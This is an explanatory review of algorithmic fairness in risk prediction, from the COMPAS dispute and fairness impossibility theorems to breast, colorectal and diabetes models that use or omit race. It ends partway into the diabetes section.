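The group with more reason to complain depends on how the hospital uses the flag. If flagged women get extra scans, it is white women, because the hospital fails to flag about four in five of those whose cancer returns. If flagged women are moved down the queue for a scarce treatment, it is Black women, because those who would have stayed well are more than five times as likely to be moved down as white women who would also have stayed well.

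A real dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, its developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of those rated high risk in each group went on to reoffend.

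Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings were correct and that the second made some imbalance of the first kind unavoidable. In the Florida records that ProPublica released, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. She links the relevant quantities with a formula:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the base rate, v is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome, and m is the missed-case rate. In the hospital example, v is 50% for both groups, so the middle term is 1. The formula gives a false positive rate of 0.25 × 0.625, or about 16%, for Black patients and 0.136 × 0.208, or about 3%, for white patients. If two groups have the same v but different p, their false positive rates and missed-case rates cannot both be equal unless the model raises no false alarms or catches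 no cases.

A different model could give white women the same two error rates as Black women. But then the cancer would return in about 35% of the white women the model flagged, compared with 50% of the Black women. Doctors who noticed this would have good reason to take a flag less seriously when the patient was white.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that can take any value. They consider three conditions:

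- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

The hospital's model meets only the calibration condition. Among women whose cancer returns, the average score is 35% for Black patients and 18% for white patients. Among women whose cancer does not return, the averages are 16% and 11%.

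Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in that group who have the outcome. So if p is the group's base rate, x is the average score of people without the outcome, and y is the average score of people with it, then (1 − p)x + py = p. Two groups with different base rates can share the same x and y only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means the score predicts perfectly.

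Even coming close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect predictions or nearly equal base rates. The theorem also applies to doctors and judges who estimate risks without software. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend giving up any particular condition. But their result means that when groups have different base rates, critics could call almost any risk score biased by some reasonable standard, so it is worth asking which standard they mean.

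In medicine, the choice of fairness measure often depends on which mistake does more damage. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024), a review of fairness definitions in health, describes a study of chest X-ray software that focused on how often the software wrongly cleared patients with a disease, since this could delay their care. A study of rapid COVID-19 screening compared both kinds of error, because missed cases can lead to poor monitoring and false alarms can lead to needless tests. Gao and colleagues note that health researchers seldom require a model to select the same share of every group, because many diseases are more common in some groups than in others.

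### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) doubt that these theorems reveal a serious dilemma. They think the theorems mostly show that several flawed definitions of fairness are incompatible.

Their main objection is that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within a group as well as on how a decision-maker treats its members. The hospital in the example offered scans to all women with a 50% risk and to none with a 10% risk, whatever their race. Its error rates differed because a larger share of the Black women had a 50% risk. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. An error rate averages over everyone in a group, including people far from the cut-off, so it is weak evidence of whether people near the cut-off faced the same standard.

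Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in a longer version of the same paper, illustrate the objection with survey data on about 15,000 American adults. About 11% of the Asian Americans and 9% of the white Americans had diabetes. If doctors screened everyone with at least a 1.5% risk, they would screen 81% of the Asian Americans and 69% of the white Americans. Among people without diabetes, they would screen 79% of the Asian Americans and 67% of the white Americans. By the usual definitions of fairness, this looks unfair to Asian Americans, who would be tested unnecessarily more often.

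Doctors could screen 75% of each group by raising the cut-off to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans. But some Asian Americans would then miss a test worth having, and some white Americans would have a test that wasn't worth having. Corbett-Davies and colleagues conclude that this harms members of both groups.

Another approach is to set the cut-off for diabetes testing by weighing costs and benefits. If early treatment is worth 50 times as much as a test costs, including the inconvenience, testing is worthwhile for anyone whose risk of diabetes is above 2%. When tests are plentiful and people agree on their value, applying this cut-off to everyone gives each person the best decision on the available evidence.

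This is convincing for diabetes screening, but it depends on having good risk estimates for everyone. Suppose the hospital also treats 1,000 Asian women, and the cancer returns in 20% of them, the same rate as for Black women. The Asian women's records contain so little information that the model gives each of them a score of 20%. This score is calibrated, and the hospital uses the same cut-off for everyone, but it flags none of the Asian women and misses all 200 recurrences. They do much worse than the Black women because the model has less information about them, not because their base rate is different.

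*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) reports that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores, so a programme that selects the highest scorers is likely to select too few people from those groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel recognise that calibration is a weak safeguard. A bank could score applicants only by neighbourhood, deliberately ignoring their incomes and credit histories. Its scores could still be calibrated, and it could use them to refuse reliable minority borrowers who live in poorer areas.

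A gap in error rates is a good reason to investigate a model, but it does not prove that the model is unfair. The gap might come from different base rates, in which case closing it could hurt people. It might also come from missing information, which the developer could collect, or from wrongly recorded outcomes. Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that a single cut-off may be wrong when resources are scarce, when mistakes harm some people more than others, or when a decision about one person affects others. With the scarce cancer treatment, for example, the hospital still has to decide who should get it first.

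### Tracing the causes of a decision

Error rates do not show how a gap arose. Causal methods try to work out whether a person's race affected the decision, and how.

The best-known version is counterfactual fairness. As Corbett-Davies and colleagues explain, it requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to a different group. A model that doesn't use race as an input can still fail this test, because race can affect its other inputs. If discrimination left a woman without good insurance, and doctors therefore found her cancer late, her race affects the output of a model that uses her cancer's stage.

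Counterfactual fairness is a very demanding standard. According to *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, a prediction is counterfactually unfair if any variable in it is sensitive to the protected trait. In breast cancer, that could rule out stage, tumour type and insurance, leaving a doctor with little information to use. A counterfactual test runs a model twice on the same case, changing only the patient's stated race, to check whether the model reacts to it. This test is much easier to pass because the rest of her record stays the same.

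Path-specific fairness is a compromise that allows race to affect a decision through some causal routes but not others. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of a college that sees only applicants' race and test scores. Race affects applicants' schooling. Schooling affects their test scores by changing how well prepared they are for college, but it can also affect the scores directly, for instance through test coaching. The college might accept the route through preparation but not the direct one.

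To apply the method, an analyst first draws a diagram of these causes and effects. She then estimates the score each applicant would have received if race had affected it differently through the rejected route only, with preparation unchanged. Finally, she checks whether the college would admit the same share of applicants using the estimated scores as it would using the real ones.

A causal diagram doesn't determine which routes from race to an outcome should be blocked. In breast cancer, one route runs from race through insurance to a late diagnosis. A doctor giving a prognosis should leave this route open, because otherwise she would tell a patient with advanced cancer how long she might have lived if it had been found sooner. A hospital allocating a scarce treatment might reasonably block the same route, especially if it accepts a duty not to compound injustice, but some of the treatment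 would then go to women who are less likely to benefit.

Another route runs through tumour type. Segregation and low income are among the suspected causes of triple-negative tumours, so this route may not be purely biological. Two researchers could agree on every arrow in the diagram and still disagree about whether the route is legitimate. They may also disagree about the arrows, because studies have left much of the breast cancer gap unexplained.

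Strict versions of path-specific fairness can also have absurd results. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that if the college applies the requirement separately to each set of applicants with identical records, then under fairly mild conditions it must give every applicant the same chance of admission. The proof starts with the applicants who have the best chance. If their race had been different, they would have had a range of test scores, including low ones. Under the requirement, their average chance across those scores must equal the best chance anyone has, so every score must carry that same chance. A hospital in the same position would have to allocate treatment by lottery.

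The phrase "if her race had been different" also poses a problem. Many statisticians hold that it only makes sense to talk about the effect of something if one can say what changing it would involve. This is fairly easy to say for an employer's impression of an applicant's race, which researchers can change by putting a different name on the same application. It is much less clear what would have to change about a Black cancer patient to make her white. Her ancestry, skin colour, parents' wealth and the place where she grew up could each have affected her health differently. Changing only her ancestry might alter her tumour but not her insurance. Researchers can study these narrower causes separately, which is often more useful, but the results do not add up to a single effect of race.

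### Equality by making predictions worse

If a developer equalises some measure of performance between groups, the software may do so by making predictions worse for the group that was doing better. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this levelling down. It gives the hypothetical example of a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer can reduce the gap by moving borderline Black patients into the high-risk group, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. When the false alarms reach an unacceptable level, the developer can close the rest of the gap by moving some white patients from high risk to low risk. The system then misses more cancers among white patients without helping any Black patients.

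Many methods do this because their designers tell them to make the groups equal while keeping as much overall accuracy as possible. The breast cancer example shows why the two instructions combine badly. The hospital missed 38% of recurrences among Black women and 79% among white women, and it could equalise these rates in either of two ways:

- It could flag another 500 white women who scored 10%. This would find 50 more recurrences and cause 450 more false alarms, so the model would classify 400 fewer women correctly.
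- It could stop flagging 167 of the 250 Black women who scored 50%. This would miss about 83 more recurrences. But half of these 167 women would have stayed well, so the model would classify as many women correctly as before.

A program that considered only accuracy and equality would withdraw the scans from the Black women, who were at higher risk to begin with, without benefiting any white woman.

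Mittelstadt and colleagues looked for this pattern in two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, using standard datasets to run example code from the toolkits' guides. The software narrowed the gaps between men and women partly by raising the worse-off group's rates and partly by lowering the other group's. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite work by Zietlow and colleagues on image recognition, in which most fairness methods reduced the average share of true cases found in every group.

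Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that these tests do not show how much of the loss was avoidable. Developers usually report only the size of the gap between groups, so readers cannot tell whether it shrank because one group did better or because another did worse. Developers could fix this with almost no extra work by publishing each group's results separately.

Philosophers have long made a similar objection to valuing equality for its own sake. A government could make access to public housing perfectly equal by abolishing public housing, but few people would call this an improvement. Most egalitarians avoid the objection because they also care about how well off people are. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that fairness software has ended up treating equality as all that matters by accident, because gaps between groups are easier to measure than welfare. Their objection is to losses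 that benefit no one else. If a hospital has only a few appointments, taking some from one group may be the only way to help another, and judging that choice requires a different argument.

They suggest instead setting a minimum standard for every group, such as the share of cancers that a system must find. This prevents the worst results of levelling down, but someone still has to choose the minimum and decide what it is worth. In the example, a hospital that had to find at least 62% of recurrences in each group would scan about 500 white women with a 10% risk. If scans are worthwhile at that risk, the hospital should also offer them to the 750 Black women with the same score. If they are not, most of the 500 white women would be better off without them, and the hospital would do more good by looking for information that could show which of them are really at risk.

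## Breast cancer tools: which uses of race help patients

American doctors have several tools for deciding who gets a mammogram, who gets extra scans and who gets which treatment. The tools predict different outcomes, and only some use race.

### When to start mammograms

The simplest tool is a rule for the age at which screening starts. In *Race and Ethnicity–Adjusted Age Recommendation for Initiating Breast Cancer Screening*, Chen, Kharazmi and Fallah (2023) worked out how that age would differ if every racial group started at the same level of risk. They used the 415,277 breast cancer deaths recorded among American women from 2011 to 2020 to calculate the chance of dying of breast cancer within the next ten years for each age and group. For the average 50-year-old woman, it was 0.329%. They then found the age at which each group reached that risk, and did the same using the average risk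 at 45 and at 40.

| If the average woman starts at | 40 | 45 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 34 | 38 | 42 |
| White women | 41 | 46 | 51 |
| Hispanic women | 43 | 49 | 57 |
| American Indian and Alaska Native women | 44 | 51 | 57 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander women | 44 | 50 | 61 |

Black women reach each threshold at a younger age than white women because they are more likely to die of breast cancer young. Among women in their forties, breast cancer kills 27 per 100,000 Black women a year, compared with 15 per 100,000 white women.

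Chen and colleagues prefer this approach to lowering the age for everyone, which would require many more mammograms and expose low-risk women to more of the harms. They also suggest that low-risk groups could start later, which is harder to defend because it takes care away from people based on a broad racial category. Asian and Pacific Islander women would both have to wait until 61, although Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* that Pacific Islander women have an increased risk of advanced breast cancer.

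A bigger problem is that knowing a group's risk of dying from breast cancer does not tell us how many deaths mammograms would prevent. Chen and colleagues did not weigh the harms of screening. They acknowledge that earlier mammograms would do little if most of the extra deaths came from fast-growing tumours that appear between screenings, though they think this unlikely. Some of the deaths may result from worse care. Chen and colleagues reply that unequal access cannot explain deaths at ages when few women of any race have routine mammograms. This addresses unequal screening but not unequal treatment, since a 44-year-old who finds a lump herself can still wait too long for surgery.

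The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an expert panel on preventive care, recommends the same starting age for all women at average risk. Its *Final Recommendation Statement* (2024) advises a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74. The panel had previously advised women in their forties to decide individually with their doctors.

The panel did use race in its evidence. It commissioned six research teams to simulate screening for all women and four to simulate it for Black women. Starting at 40 instead of 50 would prevent an estimated 1.3 more deaths per 1,000 women over a lifetime of screening, and 1.8 more per 1,000 Black women. It would also cause about 60% more false alarms, and about two more women per 1,000 would be diagnosed with a cancer that would never have harmed them.

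Under this rule, Black women can start screening two years before the age of 42 that Chen and colleagues calculated, and nobody has to record their race. The rule narrows the mortality gap less than a race-based rule would. Chen and colleagues cite a simulation in which screening Black women every two years from 40 cut the gap by 57%, but *Examining Associations between Source of Cancer Information and Mammography Behavior* explains that white women in that simulation started at 50. If white women also start at 40, the gap shrinks less but Black women are no worse off, so the size of the gap is a poor way to choose between the two rules.

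Some people wanted the USPSTF to have high-risk women start screening before 40, but the panel replied that no trial had enrolled women younger than 39. Now that the average woman starts at 40, Chen and colleagues' race-adjusted method gives Black women a starting age of 34, also without trial evidence.

Others argued that Black women die more often mainly because their follow-up and treatment are slower and worse, which earlier mammograms would not fix. The panel agreed that care after the mammogram had to improve, but still expected Black women to benefit substantially from starting at 40. It also considered yearly mammograms for Black women, which simulations suggested would narrow the gap. However, it found no trials or observational studies showing that yearly screening saves more lives than screening every two years in any group.

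A single starting age for screening can also suit Black women badly. *When “One Size Fits All” Fits None* criticises a 2024 draft guideline in Canada that kept the starting age at 50. The panel knew that breast cancer patterns among younger women vary by race, but it made no separate recommendations because it lacked data on benefits, harms and preferences in each group. So whether a race-blind rule helps Black women depends largely on the age it sets.

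### Predicting cancer or predicting dangerous cancer

Doctors use risk calculators to decide which women need more than routine mammograms. The best known is the National Cancer Institute's *Breast Cancer Risk Assessment Tool*, also called the Gail model. It estimates a woman's chance of developing invasive breast cancer (cancer that has grown into the surrounding tissue) over the next five years and up to age 90. Its inputs include her age, race, biopsies, family history, and her ages when she had her first period and first gave birth.

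The original version underestimated Black women's risk. In 2007, researchers produced a new version for Black women using data from the CARE study. They applied it to 20,278 Black women who had been considered for a cancer prevention trial. According to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 30.3% would have qualified under the new calculator, while only 14.5% had qualified under the old one. Race adjustment based on better data would have given more Black women access to the trial.

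*Validation of Breast Cancer Risk Models by Race/Ethnicity, Family History* (McCarthy, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested the current Gail model on 122,556 women who had mammograms at three American health systems. Black women had 10% more cancers than the model predicted, and white women had 3% more. This difference could be due to chance, since only 209 of the Black women developed cancer. But the paper cites another study, with 725 cases, in which the Gail model significantly underestimated Black women's risk. The National Cancer Institute also warns that the model's estimates may be too low for Black women who have had biopsies.

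The calculator is not very good at predicting which individual women will develop breast cancer, whatever their race. If one woman develops cancer and another does not, the first will have the higher score about 61% of the time among Black women and 60% among white women, compared with 50% for guessing.

Julie Palmer and colleagues took race adjustment further by building a calculator entirely from Black women's data. *Development of a Breast Cancer Risk Prediction Model for Black Women* (Stenger, 2021) reports that they compared 3,468 Black women who had breast cancer with 3,578 who did not, then tested the calculator on 51,798 participants in the Black Women's Health Study, a long-running national study. The calculator overestimated the number of cancers by only 1%, but it ranked women's risk correctly just 58% of the time, or 63% among women under 40. *Addition of polygenic risk score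 to a risk calculator* reports that adding a genetic score designed for women of African ancestry raised the overall figure from about 58% to 62%.

Race therefore seems more useful for estimating a group's average risk than for identifying which individuals within the group are at higher risk. *Performance of general-population breast cancer risk prediction models in an international consortium* (Brantley, Ahearn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for five calculators and 1.6 million women. The calculators performed about equally well across racial groups, but they predicted the number of cancers more accurately when the researchers used separate incidence rates for each group.

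All these calculators predict whether a woman will get breast cancer, not whether she will die from it. The difference matters a great deal for Black women, who get breast cancer less often than white women but die from it more often. Nationally, there are about 20 deaths for every 100 new cases among Black women and 14 among white women. (This comparison is rough, because most women who die in a given year were diagnosed earlier.) A clinic using accurate figures by race to decide which group to offer extra scans would choose white women if it went by new cancers, but Black women if it went by deaths.

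Using incidence as a proxy for danger understates the danger to Black women. In McCarthy and colleagues' data, the Gail model classified 27.2% of white women as high risk but only 17.7% of Black women. Among women who developed cancer, it had classified 41% of the white women and 32% of the Black women as high risk.

### A calculator for advanced cancer

One solution is to predict a more relevant outcome. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium (BCSC), a network of American mammography registries, has a calculator that estimates the risk of advanced breast cancer within six years. Doctors can use it to decide who should have yearly mammograms or extra scans. It uses race, along with age, weight, breast density, family history and past biopsies.

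Kerlikowske and colleagues fitted the model twice, once with race and once without, to the records of 931,186 women, who had 1,870 advanced cancers in total. The table gives their results for women screened every year. "Flagged" means the model put a woman at intermediate or high risk.

| | With race | Without race |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted advanced cancers as a share of actual ones, Black women | 100% | 61% |
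| Predicted advanced cancers as a share of actual ones, Asian women | 100% | 128% |
| Share of Black women flagged | 58.5% | 24.1% |
| Share of Asian women flagged | 3.4% | 10.2% |
| Share of Black women's advanced cancers flagged | 75.3% | 47.5% |
| Share of Asian women's advanced cancers flagged | 6.1% | 16.7% |

Removing race would lead doctors to overlook many Black women who go on to develop advanced cancer. The 100% figures are less impressive than they look, because a model of this type will match each group's average in the data used to build it. But the race-blind version makes large errors, which would deprive Black women of extra care.

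Using race also has drawbacks. The model flags more than half of all Black women, although only about 83 in every 100,000 had an advanced cancer within a year of a yearly mammogram. Most of those it flags would get more tests and more false alarms without benefiting. The model with race also misses nearly all advanced cancers among Asian women. Kerlikowske and colleagues accept this because advanced cancer is much rarer among Asian women, so more women gain than lose. That is a reasonable way to set a policy, but it doesn't help an Asian woman whose cancer the model missed. More direct measurements might reduce the conflict, and Kerlikowske and colleagues suggest adding calcium deposits visible on mammograms and a measure of social vulnerability.

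Many women's risk category depends on which outcome a calculator predicts. *Advanced Versus Invasive Breast Cancer Risk in a Screening Population* (Sprague, Gard and colleagues, 2026) compared BCSC's advanced cancer calculator with its calculator for any invasive cancer in 756,971 women. For 22.1% of them, one calculator gave an intermediate or high risk and the other did not. According to BCSC's *Why Risk Models Matter*, the advanced cancer calculator picked out more women who were Black, in their forties or overweight, or who had dense breasts.

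If a woman's race is unknown, the BCSC calculator uses data for white women, according to BCSC's *Explanation of Risk Factors*, so leaving the race box blank does not make the calculator neutral either.

### When a calculator decides who gets a scan

In 2023 Pennsylvania passed a law that requires insurers to cover extra scans for some women at high risk of breast cancer. A woman qualifies if she has extremely dense breasts, or if her breasts are somewhat less dense and a risk calculator puts her lifetime risk above 20%.

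Mahmoud, Ehsan and colleagues (2025), in *Racial Differences in Screening Eligibility by Breast Density After State-Level Insurance Expansion*, applied these two criteria to 68,478 earlier mammograms at a Philadelphia hospital, using the Gail model to estimate lifetime risk. Among women with a recorded risk score, 8.4% of the white women and 1.6% of the Black women would have qualified. Among women diagnosed with cancer within a year of a clear mammogram, the criteria covered 29% of the white women but none of the 17 Black women.

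Part of this difference is medically justified, because dense tissue can hide tumours on a mammogram and fewer Black women have very dense breasts. Seventeen is also a small number, and mammograms at this hospital missed fewer cancers among Black women than among white women, unlike in other recent research. But the lifetime risk test has the same weakness as other predictions of incidence. The criteria do not mention race, but race still affects who qualifies because it affects the calculator's results.

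DenseBreast-info's *New NCCN Guidelines Add 5-Year Risk to Breast Screening* reports that the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres, has advised doctors since March 2026 to consider MRI scans for women whose five-year risk on the Gail model is at least 1.7%. McCarthy and colleagues used almost the same cut-off when they found that the model flagged a larger share of white women. The new advice could therefore help many Black women, but white women could still get more of the extra scans.

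### Software that reads mammograms

AI models that estimate risk from the mammogram might avoid some of these problems. Mirai, one of the best known, predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer in each of the next five years. Its developers trained it on 210,819 mammography exams from one Boston hospital, according to *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis*. Mirai can also use clinical information, but it works from the images alone, so nobody has to enter the patient's race.

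The developers later tested Mirai on 62,185 patients at seven hospitals or health systems in five countries. The review *Deep Learning Approaches with Digital Mammography for Evaluating Breast Cancer Risk* reports that Mirai performed about equally well for African American and white patients.

Results elsewhere have been less consistent. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports that Mirai ranked pairs of women correctly 76% to 81% of the time in earlier tests in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. But in *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk*, a study of 3,110 women in Mexico, the figure was only 63%. It was 63% for images from one manufacturer's machines and 55% for images from another's, but this difference is uncertain because the study included only 76 cancers. If the machine matters, a model could do worse for one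 racial group simply because women in that group go to clinics with different equipment.

Two other models have done about equally well across groups. *External Validation of a Mammography-Derived AI-Based Risk Model* tested a European model on American women. It ranked them correctly 70% of the time if they were Black and 67% if they were white, a difference that was not statistically significant. Jiang, Bennett and Colditz (2025), in *Validation of a Dynamic Risk Prediction Model Incorporating Prior Mammograms*, tested a model that compares a woman's mammograms over time. It performed consistently across racial and ethnic groups among 206,929 women in British Columbia. However, only 118,093 of them had reported their race, according to AuntMinnie's *AI model predicts breast cancer risk in diverse population*.

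These studies mostly measure how well a model ranks women within a group. A model can rank Black women well and still give all of them scores that are too low, as the race-blind version of the BCSC calculator did. For a decision with a fixed cut-off, such as whether to offer an MRI, the level of the scores matters too.

Medical images can also contain information about race. Huti, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a simple model to tell whether a patient was Black or white from measurements of breast MRI scans, and it was right 60% to 70% of the time (*An Investigation into Race Bias in Random Forest Models*). Models they trained only on white patients to identify tumour types were 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate for white patients than for Black patients. The study was small and did not establish the cause of this gap.

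Software that looks for existing cancers has had clearer problems. *Age, Race Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Reading by AI* (2024) summarises a study by Nguyen and colleagues in the journal Radiology. They ran a commercial program, ProFound AI, on mammograms from 4,855 women at Duke University who did not have cancer. It wrongly marked 17% of the mammograms as suspicious. Black women were 50% more likely than white women to get a false alarm, and Asian women were 30% less likely. Women aged 71 to 80 were 90% more likely to get one than women in their fifties.

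The age difference is expected. Breast cancer becomes more common with age, so even a well-calibrated program would raise more false alarms among older women. Incidence doesn't explain the higher rate of false alarms among Black women, who get breast cancer slightly less often than white women. Nguyen and colleagues warn that radiologists who rely on programs trained mostly on white patients could call back too many Black women for further tests. Because none of the women had cancer, the study cannot show whether the program also found more of Black women's cancers.

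Doctors are starting to use AI scores to decide who gets extra scans. According to DenseBreast-info, NCCN now accepts an AI score from a mammogram as an alternative to the Gail model for its 1.7% cut-off. The MIRAI-MRI trial is measuring the benefit of using AI to select women for MRI (Targeted Oncology, 2026).

The same scores could also be used to reduce care. In an interview with CancerNetwork (2026), Mittendorf suggested that a commercial AI score could identify both women who need an MRI and women who could wait longer between mammograms. A score that is too low matters more in the second case, because it delays a mammogram the woman would otherwise have had sooner. In the first case, she misses the possible benefit of an MRI but still gets her routine mammograms.

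### Predicting survival and benefit

Survival forecasts are even riskier when hospitals use them to allocate treatment, because past survival partly reflects past care and whether patients could keep taking their drugs. Black women are more likely to stop taking hormone-blocking drugs early, which the USPSTF attributes partly to worse symptoms.

Survival records can mislead a hospital, as an invented example shows. Suppose a drug raises ten-year survival from 70% to 86% in women who finish the course, whatever their race, and does nothing for those who stop early. Three quarters of white patients finish it, but only half of Black patients do. Ten-year survival among women prescribed the drug will then be 82% for white patients and 78% for Black patients.

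A model trained on prescriptions would estimate that the drug adds 12 percentage points to white women's survival but only 8 to Black women's. If the drug were scarce, a hospital might give it to white patients first, even though it works equally well for anyone who takes it. Removing race from the model would not reliably prevent this, since other inputs could serve as proxies for race.

The same numbers support a different decision if the hospital considers what it could change. If the hospital could help every patient finish the course, for instance by treating side effects, survival would rise by another 8 points among Black patients and 4 among white patients. To see this difference, the hospital would need to know who took the drug, not only who was prescribed it.

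Randomised trials are usually a better guide to what a treatment does, but they can leave out the patients in question. The USPSTF notes that only one of the trials that established the benefits of mammography enrolled a significant proportion of Black women.

Forecasts of death from other causes raise a similar difficulty. *Validating a Model for Predicting Breast Cancer and Nonbreast Cancer Death* (Wolfson, Schonberg and colleagues, 2024) tests a model meant to help women aged 55 and over decide about mammograms. A woman who will probably die of heart disease within ten years has little to gain from finding a slow-growing tumour, and screening could lead to pointless treatment. But if poor medical care caused her heart disease, using the forecast to deny her mammograms would add to the harm. It seems better to give her the forecast and let her decide than to use it as a cut-off.

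### Ranking the uses

The table ranks these uses by how directly the prediction leads to extra help for Black women.

| Use | What happens to Black women |
|---|---|
| 1. Setting an earlier age for a first mammogram | All of them can start sooner |
| 2. Predicting advanced cancer, with race as an input | Those flagged can have yearly mammograms or extra scans |
| 3. Predicting risk from mammograms with AI | High scorers may get an MRI, but low scorers may wait longer for their next mammogram |
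| 4. Predicting any invasive cancer | High scorers may get extra scans, but fewer Black women than white women score highly |
| 5. Rationing treatment by past survival | Worse forecasts lead to less treatment |

The case for including race is strongest in the first two uses, because a higher predicted risk leads to an offer of more care, which a woman can refuse. But the ranking does not measure how many lives each use would save. Trials support mammograms for women in their forties, but not for women in their mid-thirties. Researchers are still studying whether using women's risk of advanced cancer to decide who gets extra scans reduces deaths.

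## Predicting other diseases with and without race

When researchers fitted the model for advanced breast cancer with and without race, the version without race greatly underestimated Black women's risk. Others have made similar comparisons for colorectal cancer and diabetes. These comparisons show how much race adds to a prediction, but they don't measure the benefit to patients, which is often less impressive.

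### Colorectal cancer and missing family histories

Race can improve a prediction by making up for gaps in another input. People whose parents or siblings had colorectal cancer (cancer of the colon or rectum) are at higher risk, but their records show this family history only if a doctor asked and they knew the answer. Several studies have found that family history is more complete in white patients' records, so a record of no family history is less reassuring when the patient is Black.

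Suppose that one person in five has a family history of cancer, which raises their own risk from 2% to 4%. If every white patient with a family history reports it, the white patients who report none have a 2% risk. If only half of the Black patients with a family history report it, then out of every 90 who report none, 10 have one, and the average risk is 2.2%. A race-blind model would give the same estimate to everyone who reports none, and it would be too low for the Black patients.

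Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson looked for this effect among 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, 69% of them Black (*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, 2024). They built two models that predicted colorectal cancer within ten years from age, sex, family history, past screening and habits such as smoking. The race-adjusted model also used race and could weight family history differently for Black and white participants.

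Of the Black participants, 5.9% reported a family history, compared with 8.4% of white participants, although Black participants later developed the cancer at a slightly higher rate. In the race-blind model, a reported family history raised everyone's odds of cancer by 26%. In the race-adjusted model, it raised them by 80% for white participants and 2% for Black participants. The race-blind model predicted too little cancer among Black participants and too much among white participants, and race adjustment improved the calibration for both. If a clinic screened the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, 74% of those screened would be Black under the race-adjusted model and 66% under the race-blind model. The two models were about equally good at ranking individuals.

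Missing family histories probably explain only part of this. Among participants who reported no family history, Black participants had 38% higher odds of cancer than similar white participants. In the invented example, where half of Black patients' family histories were missing, the risk rose by only about a tenth. Zink and colleagues suggest that screening, access to care and the environment also contribute.

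The race-adjusted model also has a drawback for a Black patient who knows her family history well. Compared with white participants with no family history, the model gives white participants with a family history 1.8 times the odds of cancer, but Black participants with one only 1.4 times. If her mother had colon cancer, that barely changes the model's prediction, because family history predicted little among the Black participants. That finding is uncertain, since only about 3,200 Black participants reported a family history and probably about 50 of them developed cancer. A clinic that carefully asked every patient about her relatives would have better information than either model.

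### Colorectal cancer that returns after surgery

Doctors also use risk models to decide how closely to follow patients after cancer surgery. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) studied 4,230 patients of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, which insures and treats its members. They predicted whether each patient's cancer would return within three years, and counted a recurrence as missed if the predicted risk was below 5%. They chose this low cut-off because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test.

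The race-blind model was well calibrated overall but not for Black patients. Its estimates for them were too close together, so they were too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk patients. The calibration slope, which measures this and should be 1, was 1.51 for Black patients when the model left out race and 1.09 when it included race.

The table shows the results at the 5% cut-off. Net benefit is a model's credit for the recurrences it finds minus a penalty for false alarms, expressed as a percentage of the best possible score.

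| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer returned within three years | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Recurrences missed, without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed, with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False positive rate, without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False positive rate, with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |
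| Net benefit, without race | 62.7% | 72.5% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| Net benefit, with race | 60.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 67.5% |
| Net benefit of following everyone closely | 50.5% | 70.5% | 67.5% | 62.3% |

The race-blind model missed a larger share of recurrences in every minority group than among white patients. Adding race narrowed this gap but did not reduce the overall share missed, which was 7.2% without race and 7.3% with it. Based on the table, the race-adjusted model would miss about ten more recurrences among white patients and about ten fewer among everyone else.

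Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer by most of their measures. The gaps between groups did shrink, except for the gap in false positive rates, which grew from 6 to 18 percentage points. But it is less clear that patients would be better off. Net benefit fell slightly for Black patients, because the model with race found few additional recurrences among them and raised many more false alarms. Hispanic patients would have done better if doctors had ignored both models and followed every Hispanic patient closely. All these differences are uncertain, since the study included only 554 Black and 490 Asian or Pacific Islander patients.

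They also tried building a separate model for each group, which ranked patients slightly less well. The groups were probably too small for this.

### Type 2 diabetes

Doctors can find type 2 diabetes with a blood test, but they usually test only people with at least a moderate risk. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) used national survey data on about 18,000 American adults to predict diabetes from age and body mass index (weight relative to height), with and without race.

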